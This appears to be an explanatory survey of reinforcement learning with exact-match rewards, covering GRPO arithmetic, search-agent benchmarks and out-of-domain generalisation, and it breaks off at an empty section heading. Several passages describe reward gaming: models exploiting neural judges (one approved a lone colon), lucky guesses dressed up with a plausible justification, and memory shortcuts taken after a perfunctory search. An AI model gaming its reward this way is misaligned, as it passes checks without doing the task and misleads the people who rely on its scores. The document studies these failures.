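# Exact-match rewards and out-of-domain failure in language models trained by reinforcement learning

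## Exact-match rewards and what counts as failure out of domain

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word over a very large body of text, then adjust it to answer questions, solve problems or operate tools. A common method for the later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a scoring rule gives the response a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The exact-match reward, one of the simplest in wide use, is 1 if the model's final answer matches a reference string and 0 if it does not.

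Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with exact-match rewards improves a model beyond the kind of question it trained on. Some report that scores rise on that kind of question while the model gets worse, or improves less, on others. Others find that the gains carry over well. Part of the disagreement is about how models behave, and part arises because "generalises poorly" can describe three different results.

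### How the reward works

Let $a$ be the model's final answer and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of reference answers that the dataset accepts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, write the exact-match reward as

$$R_{\mathrm{EM}}(a,\mathcal{A}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } a^* \in \mathcal{A} \text{ has } \mathrm{Norm}(a) = \mathrm{Norm}(a^*) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

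Norm is a small cleaning step that most researchers take from the scoring rules of *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), it converts the text to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. "The Eiffel Tower." and "eiffel tower" therefore match. "Eiffel Tower, Paris" does not match "Eiffel Tower", so it earns zero reward, the same as "Big Ben" would.

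People fail this test fairly often. When *SQuAD* scored one human answer per question against the other human answers, the humans reached only 77.0%, mostly because of differences such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". The cleaning step can also make different answers match. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian test on clinical nutrition, found that deleting the English article "a" turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so the two count as a match.

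Exact match is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Comparing strings takes almost no compute and needs no human ratings beyond the answer key. It also prevents a kind of cheating that is possible with the obvious alternative, a second neural network that judges answers. A model in training can stumble on text that such a judge overrates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty answer checkers, mentions judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the work that did most to popularise this style of training, DeepSeek-AI (2025) avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them during large training runs and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed that reasoning in *Search-R1* and used exact match as the whole reward.

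String comparison typically errs by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found the same contrast, and also that rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often as the model being trained gets stronger. Token F1, a popular compromise, gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. But a false answer can share most of its words with the true one and score well, as Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*.

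Exact-match rewards are hard to game through flattery, but it is less clear that they are hard to game in many other ways. A match shows that the final answer is right but not how the model reached it, so some researchers suspect that the reward teaches models patterns of answering instead of how to work answers out.

### From a score to a changed model

Exact match is one of several ways to compute a reward by checking an answer with a program. Before 2024, developers usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a reward model on people's preferences and use its ratings as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe, replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program may compare strings, test whether two formulas are equivalent, or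 run generated code against a set of tests.

Many studies in this area use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, to turn rewards into model updates.

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same question. DeepSeek-AI used 16.
2. The checker scores each response, giving rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
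4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

5. It adjusts the network so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable, with a cap on how far one update can go.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, that response gets about +2.65. (Some implementations use the slightly larger sample standard deviation, as a worked example in a course by the company Hugging Face does. This shrinks every advantage a little and changes no signs.)

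This arithmetic has several consequences for generalisation. If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, stress this because a small model will often get a whole group wrong on hard questions, and exact match gives it no credit for coming close. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses receive the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a variant that drops the division for this reason but learns less from rare successes on hard questions.

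Every word of a response also gets the same advantage, so if a model reasons badly but guesses the right answer, the update reinforces the bad reasoning along with the guess.

Most versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, usually the model before training. A weak penalty does less to prevent the model from losing abilities that the reward does not measure. According to the same textbook, many recent implementations for reasoning tasks omit the penalty. Two experiments with the same reward can therefore carry quite different risks to other abilities.

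### Other ways to train

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so exact match and token F1 are both outcome rewards. A process reward scores intermediate steps, such as a line of reasoning or a search query. Wang and colleagues, for example, give a model a reward of 1 if the documents it retrieved contain the reference answer, regardless of its final answer.

Refinement is a step in which the model rewrites its own notes, query or draft answer before finishing. In *QREF* (2026), a model rewrites a batch of search queries before they go to the search engine. Refinement is often combined with process rewards. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists AutoRefine, a method that rewards the model when its refined notes contain the reference answer. An improvement in such a system might come from the extra step, the extra reward,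 or both.

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward. Developers train the model to imitate finished responses token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). To judge how well reinforcement learning generalises, researchers most often compare it with supervised fine-tuning.

### The question sets

Much of the evidence comes from search agents, language models that issue search queries and read the results before answering. Studies of these agents often use the same few question-answering datasets, which differ mainly in the number of hops, meaning the number of separate facts the model has to find and chain together.

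Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from real Google queries and had annotators mark the answer to each on a Wikipedia page. The dataset has 307,373 training examples. Most of its questions need one search, and PopQA and TriviaQA are also single-hop.

To build HotpotQA, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that require both, collecting 112,779. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. A reader must first identify the member as Andrew Wood, then look up his earlier band, Malfunkshun. Bamboogle also has two-hop questions, but only 83 remained after Wan and colleagues removed faulty items, so a single answer changes the score by more than a percentage point.

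2WikiMultihopQA questions require more hops, from two to four. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) reports about 167,000 training questions in it and about 90,000 in HotpotQA. MuSiQue questions also require two to four hops, but they are harder. The best 7-billion-parameter model in *Search-R1* answered 48.0% of Natural Questions correctly and 19.6% of MuSiQue.

Researchers commonly train on one or two of these datasets and test on all of them. New questions from a training dataset count as in-domain, and questions from the other datasets count as out-of-domain. In *Search-R1*, Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and counted the other five as out-of-domain. Jayadas and colleagues trained only on MuSiQue, so the other six were out-of-domain. Wan and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, so HotpotQA was out-of-domain for them, although it was in-domain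 for *Search-R1*.

The out-of-domain shift in *Search-R1* is mild. The questions and the number of hops change, but the model always searches the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, gives the same kind of short answer, and is scored by exact match. Good transfer from HotpotQA to Bamboogle is therefore weak evidence about transfer from trivia to medicine. Other researchers use "out-of-domain" for a change of task or subject, which is a much harder test.

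### Three results that go by one name

The claim that exact-match training generalises poorly can refer to any of three results. The out-of-domain score may have fallen below that of the base model, meaning here the model before the reinforcement learning under study. The score may have risen, but by less than the in-domain score. Or it may be lower than the score another training method achieved. Each row of this table isolates one of these results, using invented figures.

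| Result (invented scores, %) | In-domain, before → after | Out-of-domain, before → after | Out-of-domain, after another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | 30 → 50 | 30 → 24 | 22 |
| Smaller gain | 30 → 50 | 30 → 36 | 36 |
| Beaten by another method | 30 → 50 | 30 → 50 | 56 |

Only the degradation row shows a loss. The exact-match model there beats its rival but is worse than it was before training. In the bottom row, the model gained 20 points everywhere, yet someone promoting the rival method could still write that exact match generalises poorly. A smaller gain is expected from nearly any training and is not obviously a fault, since datasets differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

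Training with an exact-match reward can push a model's out-of-domain accuracy below its starting level. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, with a reward of 1 when the final "True" or "False" matched the label. In a pilot run, accuracy on new statements rose from 29.50% to 56.75%, while accuracy on AIME 2026, a competition paper of 30 problems, fell from 69.17% to 40.00%. Some of that fall may come from cut-off responses, because the pilot model wrote longer responses and the official scoring marks a response as wrong if it reaches the length limit before finishing. A later run with the same recipe and more training data scored 65.00% on AIME 2026, not significantly below the starting point. The reward was identical in both runs, so it cannot fully explain the pilot's fall.

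Degradation can also occur without exact-match rewards. In *Search-R1*, supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score on Natural Questions from 13.4% to 31.8%, but lowered it on TriviaQA from 40.8% to 35.4% and on PopQA from 14.0% to 12.1%.

Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards over three random seeds and found that exact match performed worst every time. This is a good reason to prefer a different reward for a model of that size, but it is not evidence on its own that exact match made the model worse at anything.

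Claims that training helps less out of domain depend heavily on the baseline. In *Search-R1*, the trained version of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 22.3 points higher than the untrained model answering from memory on the two in-domain datasets, and 19.7 points higher on the five others. Measured against the untrained model given retrieved passages, the gain was larger out of domain, at 9.1 points compared with 5.8 in-domain. This second comparison is probably fairer, because the first credits training with whatever the search engine contributed.

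## Theoretical reasons why answer patterns might be learned

Suppose a model answers the question "When did Abraham Lincoln deliver the Gettysburg Address?" eight times, and the only reference answer is "1863". The table shows an invented set of responses and the advantages GRPO would give them.

| Responses | How the model reached the answer | Final answer | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
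| 1 | Read a source | 1863 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Memory | 1863 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Faulty reasoning | 1863 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Read a source | November 1863 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 2 | Memory | Wrong years | 0 | −0.77 |
| 2 | Faulty reasoning | Wrong years | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, which gives the advantages in the last column. If the lucky response reasoned that Lincoln spoke to mark the end of the Civil War, and that the war ended in 1863, the update makes the whole response more likely, including both false steps. The update also makes "November 1863" less likely, although that answer is correct and more precise than the reference.

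Researchers have proposed several ways in which this arithmetic could teach a model patterns of answering:

- The reward credits any route that ends in the right string, including guesses.
- A single number covers both what the answer says and how the model wrote it.
- Training concentrates on responses that the base model already favours.
- The group mean is a noisy baseline, so some responses get more credit than they deserve.

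### Credit for any route to the string

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a formal analysis of reward design, argues that a model can maximise an outcome reward by guessing or retrieving the answer and then writing a plausible justification for it. Honest reasoning that always reaches the right answer earns the same maximum reward. The argument therefore shows that guessing can be rewarded as highly as reasoning, but not whether training leads models to guess.

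Much depends on how often a guess succeeds. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the chance of a reward into two parts:

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

Here $p_r$ is the chance that the model reaches the answer by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the chance that it reaches the answer some other way. On a question with four options, a random pick gives $p_g = 1/4$. If the model reasons successfully 10% of the time, it earns a reward 32.5% of the time, and under a third of the rewarded responses reflect reasoning. With the same 10% success rate on an open question where one guess in a hundred is correct, 92% of the rewarded responses reflect reasoning.

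The extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes can make this worse. A single success among 16 responses gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, whether it came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess.

Guessing seems to be a small problem in open-answer mathematics. Wang and colleagues classify 55.95% of the problems in one training set, MATH-7.5K, as having answers from a bounded set, but most of those sets are large. Guessing a random whole number from −10 to 10 is right 4.76% of the time on problems with answers in that range, and averaging the paper's success rates across categories, weighted by size, gives about 1.5% for the whole dataset. Always answering "2" scores 2.69%. The 20.6% they report for picking at random from the ten most common answers cannot be right, because picking at random can't score higher than always giving the most common answer. The figure appears to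 be the share of problems that have one of those ten answers.

For search agents, they argue that $p_g$ is larger because many search paths, including wasteful ones, end in the same answer. This is a loose use of "guess", because a model that makes one useless search and then finds the answer has still found it. Answering from memory after a perfunctory search is a more worrying shortcut, and researchers can measure it directly.

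Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage however rare it is, and scales the penalties on wrong responses to balance these advantages. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on mathematics, was more accurate with SignBalance than with GRPO on two multiple-choice tests, AQuA (35.43% versus 29.53%) and SAT-Math (71.88% versus 65.62%). The SAT-Math scores fit a 64-question test, so that gain is probably about four questions. On MATH-500, which has open answers, accuracy was lower with SignBalance (53.60% versus 56.60%).

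The search-agent results are more relevant here because the reward was exact match. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with SignBalance on the *Search-R1* data averaged 37.80% over six datasets, against 36.00% for *Search-R1*. Scores on the two in-domain datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, rose by 0.05 and 0.39 points. Almost all the gain came from two out-of-domain multi-hop datasets, with 2WikiMultihopQA rising from 27.58% to 35.20% and MuSiQue from 14.94% to 17.50%. This is roughly what one would expect if GRPO had been reinforcing shortcuts. However, scores on TriviaQA and PopQA, which were also out-of-domain, hardly changed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether reasoning improved. SignBalance also still rewards lucky guesses, so its success is indirect evidence about them.

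A good reply to the worry about lucky routes is that they usually fail. In the "1863" group, the advantages of the two responses that read a source total +0.52. The three responses from memory total −0.26, as do the three from faulty reasoning. The update rewards one piece of bad reasoning but still pushes against bad reasoning overall. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this result, assuming that groups are large and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning.

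This reply is weaker for out-of-domain questions, because the reward reinforces whichever method succeeds most often on the training questions. If those questions are about famous people, recalling the answer may succeed more often than using a mediocre search engine. The model would then learn to rely on memory, which would work badly for obscure or recent facts.

### Form and content in one signal

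*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives an identity for how GRPO updates the model from a group of responses. The update is the difference between two averages, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is the average direction of change that would make the matching responses more likely, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is the same average for the non-matching responses. With $k$ matches among $G$ responses, the multiplier is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, or 0.484 for the "1863" group. The largest possible value is 0.5, so this group has nearly the maximum influence.

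The update therefore strengthens whatever distinguishes matching responses from the rest. All three matching answers are bare years, compared with four of the five others, so part of the update favours bare years.

Rejecting "November 1863" also affects what the model learns about searching. If the checker had accepted it, half of the group would have been right and the advantages would have been +1 and −1. The responses that read a source would then have totalled +2 instead of +0.52. One rejected variant cost that route about three quarters of its credit. (These sums treat a route as a unit. In practice the update acts on individual tokens, which different routes partly share.)

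Over many questions of this kind, a model could learn the answer format its training dataset expects. This would raise its in-domain score without adding any knowledge. Its score could then fall on a dataset that expects full dates, even though it could still recall the date of Lincoln's speech.

Theoretical work on faulty checkers is fairly reassuring about mistakes of this kind. In the model that Gupta and Joshi set out, a checker accepts wrong responses at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, and the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

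$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

The rule-based checker mentioned earlier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ is 0.896 and it loses about a tenth of the signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that when $J$ is positive, errors mostly slow training without changing its final result. It also finds that accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting right ones, which would make exact match's typical fault, rejecting right answers, the less harmful one.

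*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested a related prediction with checks that were too lenient but still informative on average. Wrongly rewarded responses did not become more common during training in any of its three sets of runs. The average does not show that close to half of the undeserved reward went to responses with real bugs, or that these responses clustered on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

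Clustering matters even more for exact match. The formula for $J$ assumes that every correct response is equally likely to be rejected, but exact match always accepts "1863" and always rejects "November 1863". More training cannot average out this preference because it is consistent. The theory gives some reason to expect that the model will still learn the right content, but no similar reason to expect that it will learn the right form. This mechanism needs the fewest assumptions of any in this section because it follows almost directly from the definition of the reward.

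### Concentration on what the base model already favours

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that GRPO can only reweight responses that the base model already produces. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the base model's probability of giving response $y$ to question $x$, and let the reward $R(x,y)$ be 0 or 1. They assume that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q), \qquad \beta > 0,$$

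where $\pi$ is the trained model and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far its responses have drifted from the base model's. The best possible $\pi$ multiplies the probability of every correct response by $a = e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the base model answers correctly with total probability $Q$, the trained model does so with probability

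$$f(Q) = \frac{aQ}{(1-Q)+aQ}.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, $a$ is about 148. A success rate of 0.1% becomes 12.9%, 1% becomes 60%, and 30% becomes 98%, but a rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

The gain is largest at $Q = 1/(\sqrt{a}+1)$, which is 7.6% in this example. Below that point, a better base model gains more from training. (Ni and colleagues' corollary requires only the weaker of two base models to be below the point, but the conclusion needs both to be. A base model that is always right has nothing to gain.)

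Suppose the eight responses in the "1863" group reflect the base model's true probabilities, and $a$ is large. By the theorem, the five non-matching responses, including "November 1863", almost disappear, and each matching response rises from 12.5% to about a third. Faulty reasoning that happens to end in "1863" becomes more than twice as common, but it gains nothing relative to the other matching responses, because the same factor multiplies them all. The theorem therefore supports the claim that training preserves the base model's bad habits when they produce the right string, but not the claim that training favors them over sound reasoning that produces the same string.

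The claim that the base model bounds what GRPO can do also needs qualifying, because the formula sets hardly any practical limit when the penalty is weak. Ni and colleagues trained ordinary language models with $\beta = 0.005$, which makes $a$ equal to $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. At the theoretical optimum, a correct response with a starting probability of $10^{-50}$ would become almost certain. The formula does not apply to recipes that omit the penalty.

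The practical limit comes from sampling. With groups of eight responses, a model that is right 1% of the time will get every response wrong in 92% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates from published training statistics that 44% of groups of eight give no signal. Ni and colleagues conclude broadly that GRPO struggles to find solutions the base model almost never produces. The sampling limit supports that conclusion, though for a different reason from the one in the theorem. They also show that the probability of a correct response can shrink exponentially with its length, which makes the sampling problem worse for long chains of reasoning.

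The paper's results on real models fit the theorem only loosely. Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on four datasets produced larger gains where the text was more predictable to the model: 31.2 points on mathematics and 5.2 on PharmDB, a dataset about drugs. But the model started with similar average scores on mathematics (45.20%) and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions (46.78%), and gained 31.2 points on the first and 10.5 on the second. If only $Q$ matters, its distribution across questions must differ greatly between the two datasets to produce such different gains. A simpler explanation is that the runs lasted only 30 steps and stopped far short of the optimum.

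For out-of-domain questions, the more serious gap is that the theorem treats each question separately. The objective covers only questions of the kind used in training, so the theorem implies neither a gain nor a loss on other kinds. Real models use the same weights for every question, so a change made for one can help or harm another. A more optimistic result is also limited to questions in training. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's success rate on a question settles above that of the reference model.

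### Overestimated advantages and CoRPO

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor generalisation to the group mean that GRPO uses as its baseline. Suppose the model would answer the Gettysburg question correctly half the time. The true baseline is then 0.5, but this group got three of eight right, so GRPO uses 0.375. Before division by the standard deviation, each match therefore gets an advantage of 0.625 instead of 0.5. Garg and colleagues estimate that the baseline is too low in about half of all groups, and they argue that the resulting overconfident updates lead to overfitting.

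About half of groups give underestimates, so the argument depends on overestimates doing more harm. Garg and colleagues think they do, citing evidence that GRPO settles too early on responses that are already likely. They found that GRPO similarly favoured correct responses in their own models increasingly often if those responses had been likely at the start of training.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) complicates the argument for 0/1 rewards. It considers only groups that contain both right and wrong responses, and the baseline is the group's mean reward. If a model is right 10% of the time, any such group of eight has a mean of at least 0.125, and the average is about 0.18. This baseline is too high, so correct responses to hard questions get too little credit. If the model is right 90% of the time, the average baseline is about 0.82, which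 is too low, so wrong responses to easy questions are penalized too little. Advantages are therefore systematically underestimated on hard questions and overestimated on easy ones.

CoRPO (Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization) puts a floor under the baseline:

$$b = \max(R_{\text{min}},\, \text{group mean}),$$

where $R_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest reward that counts as acceptably correct. When the group mean is above the floor, nothing changes. When it is below, the baseline rises to the floor. This removes some or all of the overestimation, and if the model's true average is also below the floor, every advantage comes out too low. Garg and colleagues accept that as the safer error.

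CoRPO reduces the credit for rare successes, and Garg and colleagues report better transfer with it. Yang and colleagues recommend roughly the opposite for hard questions. They increase the weight on these questions and report better results on five mathematics tests. The two groups measured different things, so both could be right, but the disagreement makes it harder to believe that a biased baseline is the main cause of poor generalisation.

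A floor could also make exact match worse in one respect, by penalizing "November 1863" more. With a floor of 0.5, each non-match in the "1863" group would drop from −0.375 to −0.5, and each match, including the lucky guess, would drop from +0.625 to +0.5.

Garg and colleagues describe another flaw in graded rewards. A failed response can get a positive advantage if the other responses in its group scored even worse on average. In one of their examples, a failed response with a reward of −1 was in a group that averaged −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In one early batch, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages. This can't happen with exact match, where rewards are 0 or 1, because a wrong answer scores 0 and the group mean is never below 0.

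All the experiments used graded rewards. Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to read two candidate answers to a coding or mathematics problem and rate each one. The reward was 1, 0.5, −1 or −2, depending on how clearly the model preferred the correct candidate, and the floor was 0. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO (%) | CoRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
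| Coding | Coding (in-domain) | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics (out-of-domain) | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (in-domain) | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding (out-of-domain) | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO lost about 1.5 points in-domain in both cases. Out of domain, it gained 1.5 points in one case and almost nothing in the other. The test sets had 196 coding items and 157 mathematics items, so 1.5 points is two or three items.

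These results also give little sign that GRPO damaged out-of-domain performance. For the GRPO model trained on coding, the share of hard mathematics items that it rated correctly at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.2% midway through training to 78.8% at the end. On hard coding items, which were in-domain, the share fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. Overfitting to coding should have produced the opposite pattern. CoRPO is weak evidence about exact-match rewards because only its overestimation argument applies to them and the measured benefit is small.

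### What generalisation bounds promise

A generalisation bound guarantees, with a stated probability, that a model's average score on new questions is no lower than its training score minus a penalty. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved the first useful bounds of this kind for RLVR in models with billions of parameters. For 0/1 rewards, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

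$$\text{true score} \;\ge\; \text{training score} - \left(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training questions, $n$ is the number of responses sampled for each, and $C$ is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the base model. Intuitively, a short description cannot store the answers to many questions, so if a change with a short description raises the training score, it must have captured something the questions have in common.

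An ordinary training run changes a model far too much for this bound to be useful, so Zhu and colleagues compressed the result. They trained 4-billion-parameter teacher models with RLVR, then trained a student to imitate each one while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The mathematics student's changes take up 7,726 bits, which is less than 0.02 bits for each of the 456,285 training questions. The resulting penalty is about 9 percentage points, plus about 2 more because the researchers estimated the training score from a sample. The teachers' changes took almost 15,000 times as many bits on average, which would raise the penalty far above 100 points and make the bound useless.

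The guaranteed scores were 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy in all four domains: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. This is strong evidence that the students' gains did not come from memorising training answers. The general-knowledge reward was a form of exact match that required the final answer to be identical to the reference.

A good generalization bound is much weaker evidence against learned answer patterns. A pattern such as "give only the year" takes very few bits to describe and works on new questions from the same dataset, so a model that had learned little else could still have a good bound. The database task may be an example. The base model scored only about 5%, and a query counted only if it was inside a particular pair of markers, so some of the large gain could have come from learning to use the markers.

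To cover a new domain, the guarantee requires labelled questions from that domain. The term for the size of the change then drops out, and the penalty depends only on the number of test questions and responses. With the 4,096 questions and 64 responses per question that Zhu and colleagues used, the penalty is about 2.4 points at 95% confidence. This cross-domain guarantee is in effect an ordinary test score minus a margin of error, so it cannot predict how a model will do in an untested domain.

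Zhu and colleagues tested each of the four students on the other three domains. In nine of the twelve student-domain pairs, the guaranteed score was higher than the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student transferred best, improving on the base model in all three other domains and by 25.9 points on general knowledge. The worst pair was the database student on mathematics, where the guaranteed score was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. Without the margin of error, the measured loss was roughly 1.6 points, which is small for such a large change of domain. The teachers had trained without a penalty for drifting from the base model, so that penalty cannot explain the small losses.

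The compression might explain it. The bounds apply to students that could change very little and that learned by imitating a teacher, not directly from the reward. A full-sized RLVR model can change far more, and could lose abilities that its compressed student keeps.

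## Experiments on artificial tasks with a controlled shift

Ordinary question sets are poorly suited to testing whether training teaches a model narrow methods. Nobody knows everything that was in the model's training data before reinforcement learning began, so a test question that looks new may resemble many in that data. A trivia answer also reveals little about how the model reached it. Some researchers therefore invent tasks whose rules they control. They can then state exactly how the test questions differ from the training questions, and they can choose tasks on which different methods of solution are easy to tell apart. However, puzzles about strings and playing cards are far from most of what people want models to do. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses such puzzles to isolate causes and does not treat them as a substitute for real tests.

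### Inverting string functions

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model a function's code and an output string, and asked it for several different inputs that produce that output. One of their functions takes a string of digits, replaces the first digit with the sum of the first and last digits modulo 5, reduces each middle digit modulo 5, and drops the last digit.

A sample question asks for three inputs that this function turns into "424331344". It is easy to work backwards, which Pang and Wang call derivation. The last eight digits of the output become the middle of the input, and the input's first and last digits only have to add up to 4, so "0243313444" and "1243313443" both work. The other method, which they call enumeration, is to guess whole ten-digit strings and check each one, but only about one in two million is right.

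They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions and kept another six for testing. In every one of these functions, several inputs can give the same output. The in-domain test used the six unseen functions, with target strings of four to six digits and two solutions required, as in training. Four harder tests changed something further:

- *More Answers* requires three to six solutions.
- *Longer Outputs* has targets of six to ten digits.
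- *Longer Outputs & More Answers* makes both changes.
- *Length Change* uses functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input. In training the two lengths were always equal.

The trained model, which Pang and Wang call Mono, scored about 91% in-domain and above 80% on More Answers, but only 6% on Length Change. It used derivation in 85% of in-domain responses but in fewer than half of the responses on each of the three harder sets. In most failures, the model kept trying digits in a loop until it reached the length limit.

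Exact string matching cannot have caused this failure, because Pang and Wang did not use it. Their checker runs the function on each submitted input and accepts any input that works, so no correct answer could lose its reward the way "November 1863" did. It also gives partial credit when only some of the required solutions are right. A more tolerant answer check would not have prevented the failure, which suggests that the cause was outcome rewards in general or the training questions.

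Pang and Wang plot accuracy during training but give no score for the untrained model on the string tests, so we cannot tell from the 6% on Length Change whether training made the model worse. The gain was at most 6 points, while in-domain accuracy rose to about 91% from a level they describe as low. This is an extreme case of the "smaller gain" kind of failure. On six mathematics tests, the average went from 35.1% before training to 35.9% after it, so there was no general loss of ability in mathematics.

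Some of the apparent switch to guessing may be derivation that got stuck. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, labelled the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 96 of 100. But its instructions were to classify a response as a loop if it began with sound derivation and then spent most of its length repeating itself, and Pang and Wang count loops as enumeration. Length Change also differs from training in more than length. All six of its functions use remainders after division by 5, unlike the training functions Pang and Wang list, and the sample question has a nine-digit target and asks for three answers. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

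Pang and Wang chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the task was at the edge of its ability. They tried two other models and set them aside. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% in-domain after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 updates, which left little to study. This choice is reasonable for studying a mechanism, but it leaves open how common the problem is, especially in stronger models.

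### Adding questions with one solution

To address this, Pang and Wang made half of the training questions use functions in which each output comes from exactly one input, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. These questions resemble the tests less than the original ones do, because they ask for a single answer, and they are not clearly harder. Even so, the resulting model, Mixed, did much better than Mono on Length Change and about as well in-domain. Over three runs on Length Change, Mixed averaged 21.7% accuracy against 5.3% for Mono, and used derivation in 93.3% of responses against 48.3%.

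The controls are fairly good. Training on more functions of the original kind did not help, so variety alone does not explain the result. Repeating the comparison with new functions gave the same ordering, although those functions were easier and Mono did less badly on them.

Pang and Wang attribute the improvement mainly to the change of method, but judging by their figures, this was probably the smaller part. In the main run, Mono scored 6.0% on Length Change and used derivation 48.0% of the time, so its derivations scored at most 12.5% on average, even if they earned all of its points. Using derivation as often as Mixed did, 91.6% of the time, would have raised Mono's score to at most 11.5%, whereas Mixed scored 25.2%. More than two thirds of the gain must therefore have come from carrying out a method more successfully rather than from choosing derivation more often.

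Tests of other mixtures also show that accuracy depends on more than the method the model uses. When three quarters of the questions had one solution, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than with an even split. In a sample of 128 questions on which the mixtures led to different results, it made execution errors on 32.8%, compared with 24.2% for the even split. It also sometimes gave fewer solutions than the question required, probably because it had trained less on questions with more than one.

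Mixed also averaged 39.8% on the six mathematics tests, 4.7 points above the untrained model. This is weak evidence of wider transfer, because most of the gain came from three small competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), where it amounts to about nine more correct answers out of 100.

### How an outcome reward can credit good steps

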